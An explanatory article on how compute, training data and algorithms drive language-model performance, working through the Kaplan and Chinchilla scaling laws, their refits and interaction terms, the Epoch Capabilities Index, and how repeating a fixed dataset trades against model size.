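# How compute, training data and algorithmic efficiency together explain gains in neural network performance

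## The three inputs and how performance is measured

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of adjustable numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers set those numbers by training the network, which means running it on examples, measuring its errors, and adjusting the numbers to reduce the errors. The best-known networks today are large language models, which work with text. Researchers usually attribute the improvement in these models to three inputs. Developers have used more computation for training (compute), gathered more and better examples (data), and found methods that get better results from the same compute and data (algorithms).

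Much of the careful measurement of these inputs concerns language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explained that they studied language because text data is plentiful and performance ranges from very poor to very good, which let them follow trends over more than seven orders of magnitude in scale.

### Training, and what it costs

A language model's basic task is to predict the next token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into these pieces. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training procedure. The developer starts with random numbers in the network and feeds it real text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens before it. A formula turns those probabilities into a measure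 of error, and the training program adjusts the network to make the real text slightly more likely. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the text already contains the right answers.

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. D is the number of tokens in training. Kaplan and colleagues trained on 96 gigabytes of web text, about 16 billion words, which their tokenizer split into 23 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 tokens per word.

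Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole process. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb for it. To make a prediction, the network multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which comes to about 2N operations per token. Working out how each parameter contributed to the error costs about twice as much again, or 4N. That makes 6N per token, and over D tokens:

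C ≈ 6ND

Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained at DeepMind, makes a convenient example. It has 70 billion parameters, and its training took in 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need almost 19 years to perform that many operations. The reported budget is 5.76 × 10^23, so the rule's estimate is about 2% too high. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had the same budget, with 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. For Gopher, the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23, which is about 12% too low. The approximation is accurate enough to compare models whose compute differs tenfold, but not those that differ by only 10%.

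The formula links compute and training data. D counts the tokens the network processes, so at a given model size, doubling the text doubles the compute. A second full pass through the same text (each pass is an epoch) takes as much compute as the first but adds no new text. With a fixed amount of compute, the only way to process more tokens is to train a smaller model.

### Loss

The measure of error in training is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". To use invented numbers, suppose that each word is one token and that the model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" a probability of 0.2 after "I really", and "chocolate" a probability of 0.02 after "I really like". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities,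 which are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91, so it is 2.84. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model achieves this because real text contains choices that nobody could predict.

Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale. It is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 17, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 17 equally likely tokens each time. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) does so when proposing the measure as a common yardstick for AI companies. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also describes training a predictor as equivalent to training a compressor. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store it.

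A loss value means little unless you know which text the model was predicting. Chinchilla has a perplexity of 7.16 on WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, which corresponds to a loss of 1.97. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The two losses are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's test text is computer code, which tends to repeat itself far more than encyclopedia prose does. OpenAI's numbers are useful because the company measured 13 of its models on one fixed set from its own codebase, as Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and held this code out of training.

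Testing on held-out text matters because a model can memorise its training text. Gopher's perplexity on WikiText-103 was 7.75, which is worse than Chinchilla's, but Hoffmann and colleagues warned that some of Chinchilla's lead might be spurious. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, which may have included some of the test articles, so the researchers put more weight on exam-style tests.

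The choice of test set seems to affect the measured loss more than the ranking of models. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia as well as on web text, the losses differed by a roughly constant amount and fell together.

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, so it can differ between models that predict text equally well. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,200 bytes (about as many characters, in English) equally well, and the negative logarithms for the whole passage add up to 600 for each. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 300 tokens, the loss per token is 2.0. If the other cuts it into 240 longer tokens, the loss is 2.5. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that some constants in their formulas have no fundamental meaning because they change with the vocabulary and tokenization. Dividing the total by a quantity that doesn't depend on the tokenizer,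 such as the number of bytes, avoids this problem, and both models in the example then score 0.72 bits per byte. Hoffmann and colleagues reported bits per byte for some of their comparisons.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the published figures for OpenAI's series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, uncorrected figures would understate the later models' progress.

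### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

People use language models to fix programs or answer questions, and rarely to predict Wikipedia text. To measure how well models do such work, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that a benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models all score near the top and the results no longer separate them.

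Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which joins many benchmarks into one scale. Most models have taken only some of the tests, but the tests overlap enough to link models that never sat the same one, much as examiners can compare pupils who took different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A statistical procedure estimates all of these at once from the scores alone. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on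 WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the fit determines every other model's score. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026.

The best argument for combining so many skills into one number is that models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is high, but a model that excels in one narrow field can still get a low ECI. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can inflate the score by tuning models to particular benchmarks, and that a model's score may change slightly when new results are added to the fit, even if nobody has retested that model.

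Loss and ECI therefore measure different things. Loss is an average over every token of some text, including many that have no bearing on any task, and a developer can compute it right after a network's initial training. ECI depends on whether the finished product gets answers right. The two usually move together, but a model can improve on one and not the other. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. Such a model has infinite perplexity but might still be extremely capable.

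Ivanov also measured the gap in practice, using 19 reasoning models with publicly available parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose underlying networks had the same loss after correction for tokenizers, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. This suggests that about half the pace of improvement came from something that loss does not measure. The sample is small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

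### Where the computation goes

That "something" has two parts, pretraining and post-training. Pretraining is the next-token training described so far, and it is the first and most general stage. In post-training, developers show the pretrained model examples of good answers and then typically use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

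Models also use computation to answer. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies, and the network has to run once for every token. Each run takes only the 2N operations of a prediction, because the parameters are not adjusted afterwards. For a model of Chinchilla's size that is 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a reply of 100 tokens takes 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP and one with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as much. This computation is not counted in C. It does not lower the loss either, as overfeed.news reports that OpenAI says such reasoning does not change a model's perplexity.

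Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show how much performance can improve after pretraining. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, on the same pretrained network. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133 and R1 at 140, and the uncertainty ranges do not overlap. The gain must come from different post-training and from the reasoning that R1 writes out. The scores can't be used to separate the two effects, because post-training taught R1 to reason at length.

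### What counts as an algorithm

In this field, "algorithm" covers the architecture (how a network's parts connect), the optimizer (the rule for turning errors into adjustments) and the rest of the training recipe, such as how large the adjustments should be at each stage. It also covers how to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens. The boundary between algorithms and data is disputed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts gains from better data and better methods together, and calls the usual label, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

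Chinchilla shows why it matters how the three inputs are defined. It had the same compute budget as Gopher and a quarter of the parameters, but it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla was trained on far more text, which suggests that the gain came from data. The gain is also algorithmic, because DeepMind could have trained Gopher the same way had it known how best to split the budget between model size and training data. Compute contributed too, because DeepMind learned this from more than 400 training runs. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the split, since DeepMind also switched to a better optimizer and modified the tokenizer.

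The same difficulty arises at the scale of the whole field. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes more of the gain to growth in compute than to new methods. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, however, reports that new methods save more as compute grows. If so, some of the gain depends on both. If three inputs rise together and each changes the effect of the others, it is unclear what it means to say that one of them explains a gain.

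## How loss depends on model size and data together

A developer who runs short of text can train a larger model instead, and one who wants a model that is cheap to run can train a smaller one on more text. To judge these trades, we need to know how loss responds when model size and data change together. Researchers describe this relationship with a scaling law, a formula they fit to the losses of many trained models and use to predict the loss of new runs.

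The most widely used scaling law came out of the Chinchilla project. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

### What each term means

E is the irreducible loss, which is the loss of an ideal predictor that assigns every next token its true probability. A/N^α is the loss added by finite model size, because a network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor even with perfect training. B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, because training makes a limited number of adjustments using a limited sample of text.

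For Chinchilla, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.937

The irreducible loss makes up 87% of the total. More parameters and more tokens can reduce only the remaining 0.247, about two thirds of which is the data term.

The exponents determine how quickly the size and data terms shrink. Doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 18%. Halving the size term takes a model 7.7 times larger, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that theory for simpler cases suggests exponents of about 0.5, in which case a fourfold increase in parameters or tokens would halve the corresponding term.

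The formula also accounts for Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher. Gopher's size term is 0.052 and its data term is 0.251, for a loss of 1.993. Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, which lowers its loss by 0.031, but it was trained on less than a quarter as much text, which raises its loss by 0.088.

### Why developers had built models like Gopher

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a different formula:

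L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Their constants were α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. This law has no irreducible term, although they acknowledged that the loss must level off eventually. They concluded from their measurements and a companion formula for loss during training that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text.

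Developers acted on this. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different durations each and found the lowest loss at every level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and located the size that minimized loss. Third, they used the formula above. The best model size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. They also tested their recommendation directly against Kaplan's rule with a budget of 10^21 FLOP. A model of 2.80 billion parameters, close to the size they recommended, reached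 a lower loss than one of 4.74 billion, close to the size Kaplan's rule recommends.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the two groups' disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments at each stage of training. Kaplan's group had used one schedule length for all runs, which makes short runs perform worse than they could. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that differences in how the groups counted parameters better explain the disagreement. Kaplan's group left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers the network can process. This table is a small share of a large model's parameters, but it makes up about half of the total in a network with 10 million other parameters, and many of Kaplan's models were small.

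Pearce and Song applied the Hoffmann formula to models of the sizes Kaplan's group had used, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. The best model size then appeared to grow as C^0.74 to C^0.78, depending on the constants, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's schedule to Hoffmann's only raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation implies it should fall. The two sets of measurements therefore mostly agree, and Kaplan's error came from extending a trend in small models to large ones.

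### The best split of a fixed budget

The compute-optimal split follows from the Hoffmann formula and C = 6ND. With C fixed, a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The size term then falls by about α% of its value, and the data term rises by about β% of its value. As long as the fall is greater than the rise, the developer should make the model larger. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

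α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). E drops out, because it is the same for every split. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget.

The published constants do not reproduce the model size that Hoffmann and colleagues reported from this method. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the constants give 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter, but the reported size was 40 billion parameters. Their first method gave 67 billion, and they trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

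### The refit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the discrepancy to two faults. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 of the runs from a published chart, reading the loss of each run from the colour of its dot. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

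One fault was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. That alone moves the optimum for Gopher's budget from 40 billion parameters to 32 billion. The other fault was that the fitting procedure stopped before it reached the best constants, as Hoffmann's group later confirmed. This early stopping also explains why the original paper gave such a narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent on model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

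The refitted constants put the optimum for Gopher's budget at 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. This is almost exactly the model size and token count DeepMind used. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a similar optimum for a different collection of web text, with 70.0 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens at the same budget, although its fit assumed that α and β are equal, based on Hoffmann's results.

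The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter also holds despite some errors in the underlying data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that Hoffmann's reported model sizes differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same architectures. The best ratio stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used. Adding a constant to every model's size affected the ratio more, because this distorts small models more than large ones and so changes the trend. Kaplan made this kind of error by omitting the embeddings.

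The rule is much less certain at larger scales. For budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Trading data for compute

The formula gives substitution an exact meaning. Choose a loss, L₀, and find every combination of N and D that reaches it. On a chart with parameters on one axis and tokens on the other, these combinations form a curve of equal loss, like a contour line on a map. Substituting compute for data means moving along this curve towards fewer tokens and more parameters. The price is the increase in 6ND along the way. For a given amount of data, the model size on the curve is

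N = [A / (L₀ − E − B/D^β)]^(1/α)

With the published constants, the starting loss for Chinchilla is L₀ = 1.937. If the developer has only half the text, 0.7 trillion tokens, the data term rises from 0.163 to 0.198. To keep the same loss, the size term has to fall from 0.083 to 0.049, a factor of 1.72. The model must grow by a factor of 1.72^(1/0.34), or about 4.9, to 345 billion parameters. It processes half as many tokens, so the compute rises by a factor of 4.9/2, or about 2.5.

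With a quarter of the text, 0.35 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.241. That leaves 0.006 for the size term, about a fourteenth of its earlier value. The model must grow by a factor of about 2,200, to about 150 trillion parameters, and compute must grow by a factor of about 550.

At 0.32 trillion tokens, the data term alone uses up the whole 0.247. Below that, no model is large enough. A larger model does nothing to the data term in this formula. It can only offset a shortage of text by reducing its own penalty, and that penalty can't go below zero. However much compute a developer spends on size, the loss stays above

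E + B/D^β

By these constants, a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941 even if it were infinitely large, slightly worse than Chinchilla's.

Compute becomes a worse substitute for data long before the data reaches its floor. At Chinchilla's model size and amount of data, a model must be 1.6% larger to keep the same loss after a 1% cut in data. Once the data has been halved, a further 1% cut requires a model 3.5% larger, and at a quarter of the data it requires one 41% larger.

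The pattern is the same for any positive constants, but their values determine how much more data makes up for a smaller model, or how many more parameters make up for less data. The table repeats the example with Hoffmann's unrounded constants and with the refitted ones. In each case, the target is the loss that those constants predict for Chinchilla.

| Constants | With half the data | With a quarter of the data | Least data for the same loss |
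|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 345 billion parameters, 2.5 times the compute | 153 trillion parameters, 550 times the compute | 0.32 trillion tokens |
| Published, before rounding | 267 billion parameters, 1.9 times the compute | 9.2 trillion parameters, 33 times the compute | 0.27 trillion tokens |
| Refitted | 170 billion parameters, 1.2 times the compute | 1.04 trillion parameters, 3.7 times the compute | 0.19 trillion tokens |

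Halving the data takes between 1.2 and 2.5 times the compute to reach the same loss, a fairly narrow range. For a quarter of the data, the estimates differ by a factor of almost 150, mostly because one exponent was rounded in its third decimal place. The compute needed depends on how much loss the data term leaves for the size term. Near the floor, that amount is a small difference between two larger numbers. It is 0.006 with the rounded constants, 0.016 before rounding and 0.032 with the refit.

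Under the refit, the first cuts in data also require less extra compute, because Chinchilla is almost exactly at the compute-optimal split between model size and data. A model about 1% larger can offset a 1% cut in data there, so the compute hardly changes. With the rounded constants, Chinchilla is already too large for its data, and further cuts make the imbalance worse. The refit is the better guide because it fits the reconstructed runs best and agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods. Under it, a developer with Gopher's 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla after all, but would need 2.2 trillion parameters and almost seven times Chinchilla's compute.

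Developers more often move along the curve in the other direction, toward smaller models and more data. The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for a training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. With the refitted constants, a model half of Chinchilla's size reaches the same loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it takes 30% more compute, but each token it later produces takes half as much. A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters, however, could not reach Chinchilla's loss on any amount of text.

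### Do the two terms simply add?

The Hoffmann formula adds the size and data terms together, which implies that they don't interact. If doubling the data lowers the loss of a small model by 0.03, it should lower the loss of a large model by the same amount. Hoffmann's group assumed this form for a theoretical reason and did not test it separately.

In *Skaling*, a 2026 study at Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues tested whether the effects of model size and data on loss simply add. They used 404 published runs, covering a grid of model sizes and data budgets, to estimate how the benefit of extra data changes with model size. If the effects simply added, that benefit would be the same at every size. They found an interaction across the whole grid, with larger models mostly gaining more from the same extra text. Simple addition worked well in the middle of the grid, but its errors grew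 to several percent in the corners, where a model had far too much or far too little data for its size.

Their remedy is a single extra exponent, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the additive Hoffmann formula. With k below 1, increasing model size or data helps more when the other is larger. The fit gave k = 0.41 on the published grid and 0.31 on a grid of 134 runs that Videau and colleagues trained themselves. When they used the second fit to predict three much larger runs, the average error was 0.70%, compared with 5.17% for the additive formula. On Hoffmann's runs, k was 0.77 and the two formulas were about equally accurate.

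Other groups have found similar results. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the two effects "do not appear fully separable" and that a formula with an interaction fits better at the extremes. In *Predictable Scale* (2025), the source of the 404 runs, both the coefficient and the exponent of the data term vary with model size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula fits Hoffmann's runs well overall, but that its predictions get worse the further they extend beyond the compute of the runs used to fit it.

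Simple addition is therefore an approximation, but the argument about substitution still holds. The curves of equal loss keep their shape, because two combinations of N and D have the same loss in the new formula whenever the sum inside the brackets is the same. The outer exponent changes only the loss on each curve. For a fixed D, increasing N still cannot reduce the loss below a floor, which is now E + (B/D^β)^k. The compute-optimal split has the same algebraic solution as before.

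The fitted constants differ between grids of training runs, though, and so does the estimated trade-off between model size and data. With the constants from the published grid, matching Chinchilla's loss takes at least roughly 0.3 trillion tokens, however large the model. With those from Meta's own grid, the minimum is roughly 0.8 trillion, so no model could match Chinchilla with only half its data. Neither figure is a good estimate for Chinchilla, because both extrapolate the formula to more than a hundred times the compute of any run in the fit, and the two grids used different text. The gap between them does suggest that the size of the minimum is much less certain than its existence.

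Estimates of the best split between model size and data are equally fragile at large scale. On the published grid, the best ratio for a budget of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is about 380 tokens per parameter under simple addition and 20 to 40 under the formula with the interaction. On Meta's own grid, the best ratio under the formula with the interaction rises with compute instead of falling. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and architecture, and warn that poorly chosen training settings can distort the measured interaction.

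Runs with the least data call for the most caution, because substituting model size for data leads to such runs. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. In the refitted example with a quarter of the data, the model has about 0.34 tokens per parameter, so using that little data probably requires more than 3.7 times the compute.

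The irreducible loss is not well measured either. Adding the interaction lowered the estimate of E from 1.75 to 1.14 on Meta's grid and from 0.45 to 0.03 on the published one. Videau and colleagues cannot tell a constant from a term that shrinks very slowly, because none of their runs came close to levelling off. They therefore do not take the estimate of 0.03 to mean that loss can fall to nearly zero. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) has the same problem with 117 models trained on computer code. The Hoffmann formula gives an irreducible loss of 0.22 with an average error of 1.03%, while a more flexible formula gives zero with an average error of 0.82%.

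### What the formula holds fixed

The constants apply to one training method and one kind of text. For code, the fitted size exponent is 0.49 and the data exponent is 0.30, which puts the best ratio at about 95 tokens per parameter for a budget of 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that higher-quality text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. The optimum also differs for diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several rounds instead of producing it one token after another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times more data for these models than Hoffmann's rule does, with a correspondingly smaller model.

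A better algorithm can therefore change any of the five constants, which changes the whole family of equal-loss curves. Hoffmann's more modest advance was a rule for choosing a better point on the existing curves. The gain grows with the budget because the two rules diverge.

The formula also assumes that the model sees each token once. Hoffmann's group kept almost entirely to this in the runs behind the fit, so they could treat the loss on training text as a fair estimate of the loss on new text. (Chinchilla's own training departed from it slightly, with about 1.2 passes through the main collection of web pages and 3.4 through Wikipedia.) Under this assumption, D measures both the amount of distinct text and the amount of training, so halving D in the worked example halves both. A developer with only 0.7 trillion tokens could train on them twice, but the formula has no term for repeated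 text.

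## Using compute to get more from a fixed dataset

Repeated text matters more each year because training compute grows much faster than the supply of new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute quadruples. If parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, as Hoffmann's group found, four times the compute requires twice the tokens. After five years, training would require 32 times as many tokens, but the web would hold only 16% more text.

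Forecasts of when the text will run out have moved later. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues) cites an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality English text would be exhausted by 2024. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a later projection by Villalobos and colleagues that all public human-written text will be exhausted by 2028.

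### What a second pass is worth

The simplest way to use more compute on a fixed dataset is to train on it again. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the data. In one set of experiments, they fixed the amount of distinct text and varied the model size and the number of passes. In another, they fixed the compute and reduced the distinct text, so that some models trained only on new tokens while others repeated old ones. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

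They summarized the results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes over the data. The constant R* controls how fast repeats lose value, and they estimated it at about 15 by fitting the formula to their results. D′ then replaces D in the Hoffmann formula. They discounted parameters in the same way when a model was too large for its data.

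| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the distinct text | Value of the last pass compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.72 | 85% |
| 8 | 6.59 | 65% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |

Suppose a developer wants a model of Chinchilla's size but has only a quarter of its text, 0.35 trillion tokens. With four passes, R is 3:

D′ = 0.35 × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15))] = 0.35 × 3.72 ≈ 1.30 trillion

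With the refitted Hoffmann constants, the loss with repetition is just 0.002 higher than with 1.4 trillion fresh tokens, for the same compute. Slightly more repetition, about 4.35 passes, would close the gap and use 9% more compute. Reading the quarter once and enlarging the model instead took 1.04 trillion parameters and 3.7 times the compute. Repetition therefore needs far less compute here than a larger model does, although the formula somewhat understates the penalty for repeating data. For the 8.7-billion-parameter comparison, the same calculation predicts a difference of about 0.2%, less than half the measured difference.

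As the number of passes grows, D′ approaches 16 times the amount of distinct text, so repeating a fixed dataset can reduce the loss only to a certain level.

### When another pass does harm

The bottom rows of the table are too optimistic. In some of the experiments, including runs with 44 passes, the loss on new text fell and then rose again because the model overfit, learning quirks of its training text that don't carry over to other text. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that their formula doesn't account for this, since it assumes that a further pass never makes the model worse, even if it adds nothing.

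Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for it. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The data term includes repeated tokens in full, but each repeat also adds to the loss. This increase is greater when the model is larger or the text is shorter.

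Their fitted constants (B = 4,964, β = 0.427, P = 0.023) predict when to stop repeating the data. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million distinct tokens, each repeat adds 0.029 to the loss. The eighth pass lowers the data term by 0.034 and the ninth by 0.028, slightly less than the repeat adds, so training should stop after eight passes. For a model with a billion parameters and the same text, each repeat adds 0.115, and training should stop after three passes. A version with four fitted constants, in which each repeat does more damage than the last, gives almost the same stopping points.

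The simple law accounts for 95% of the variation in loss among their runs with repeated data, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. Lovelace and colleagues also trained the model that each formula predicts to be best for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The Hoffmann formula, which counts repeated tokens as new, gives 700 million parameters and 10 passes over the data, and that model reached a perplexity of 20.4. The effective-data formula gives 950 million parameters and 7 passes, which produced a perplexity of 19.3. The four-constant version of the new law gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, which produced a perplexity of 17.7.

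This reverses the earlier advice of Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended putting additional compute into more passes before larger models. Lovelace and colleagues trace that advice to a base formula fitted on Hoffmann's runs, which describes Muennighoff's single-pass runs poorly. Refitting the formula moved the recommendation towards larger models. But this new recommendation comes from a recalculation, while Muennighoff's group had trained two models on 25 billion distinct tokens to compare them. The model with 27% fewer parameters and more passes beat the one the Hoffmann formula recommended. The best balance between model size and number of passes at that scale is still unsettled.

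Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, show that whether larger models make worse use of repeated text depends on whether the amount of distinct text grows with model size. In their experiments, the disadvantage of repeated text compared with the same amount of fresh text depended on the number of extra passes divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter. When every model had 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When each model had 2.5 distinct tokens of web text per parameter, the best number stayed near 4 from 23 million parameters to 1.2 billion.

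Repeating each chunk of text many times in a row, instead of cycling through the whole dataset, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Repetition became harmful after fewer repeats for computer code than for books, probably because code is more predictable.

### Changing the recipe

Kim and colleagues asked what a developer should do with a fixed dataset and no limit on compute. They took 200 million tokens of web text and began with the standard recipe, tuning the number of passes over the data at each model size. Too many passes or too many parameters raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss they reached this way was 3.75.

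They first changed the weight decay, which shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero at every training step. A parameter therefore stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero, which a pattern that recurs across the text can do more easily than a quirk of one passage. The usual setting is 0.1, which shrinks parameters by 0.01% a step at a learning rate of 0.001. The best setting for their two largest models was 3.2, more than 30 times as strong.

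With weight decay, learning rate and passes all tuned for each size, larger models were better throughout the range they tested, up to 140 times the compute-optimal size for so little text. The losses fit

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. Doubling the model roughly halves its distance from 3.43. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 implies a reduction of only about a fifth.

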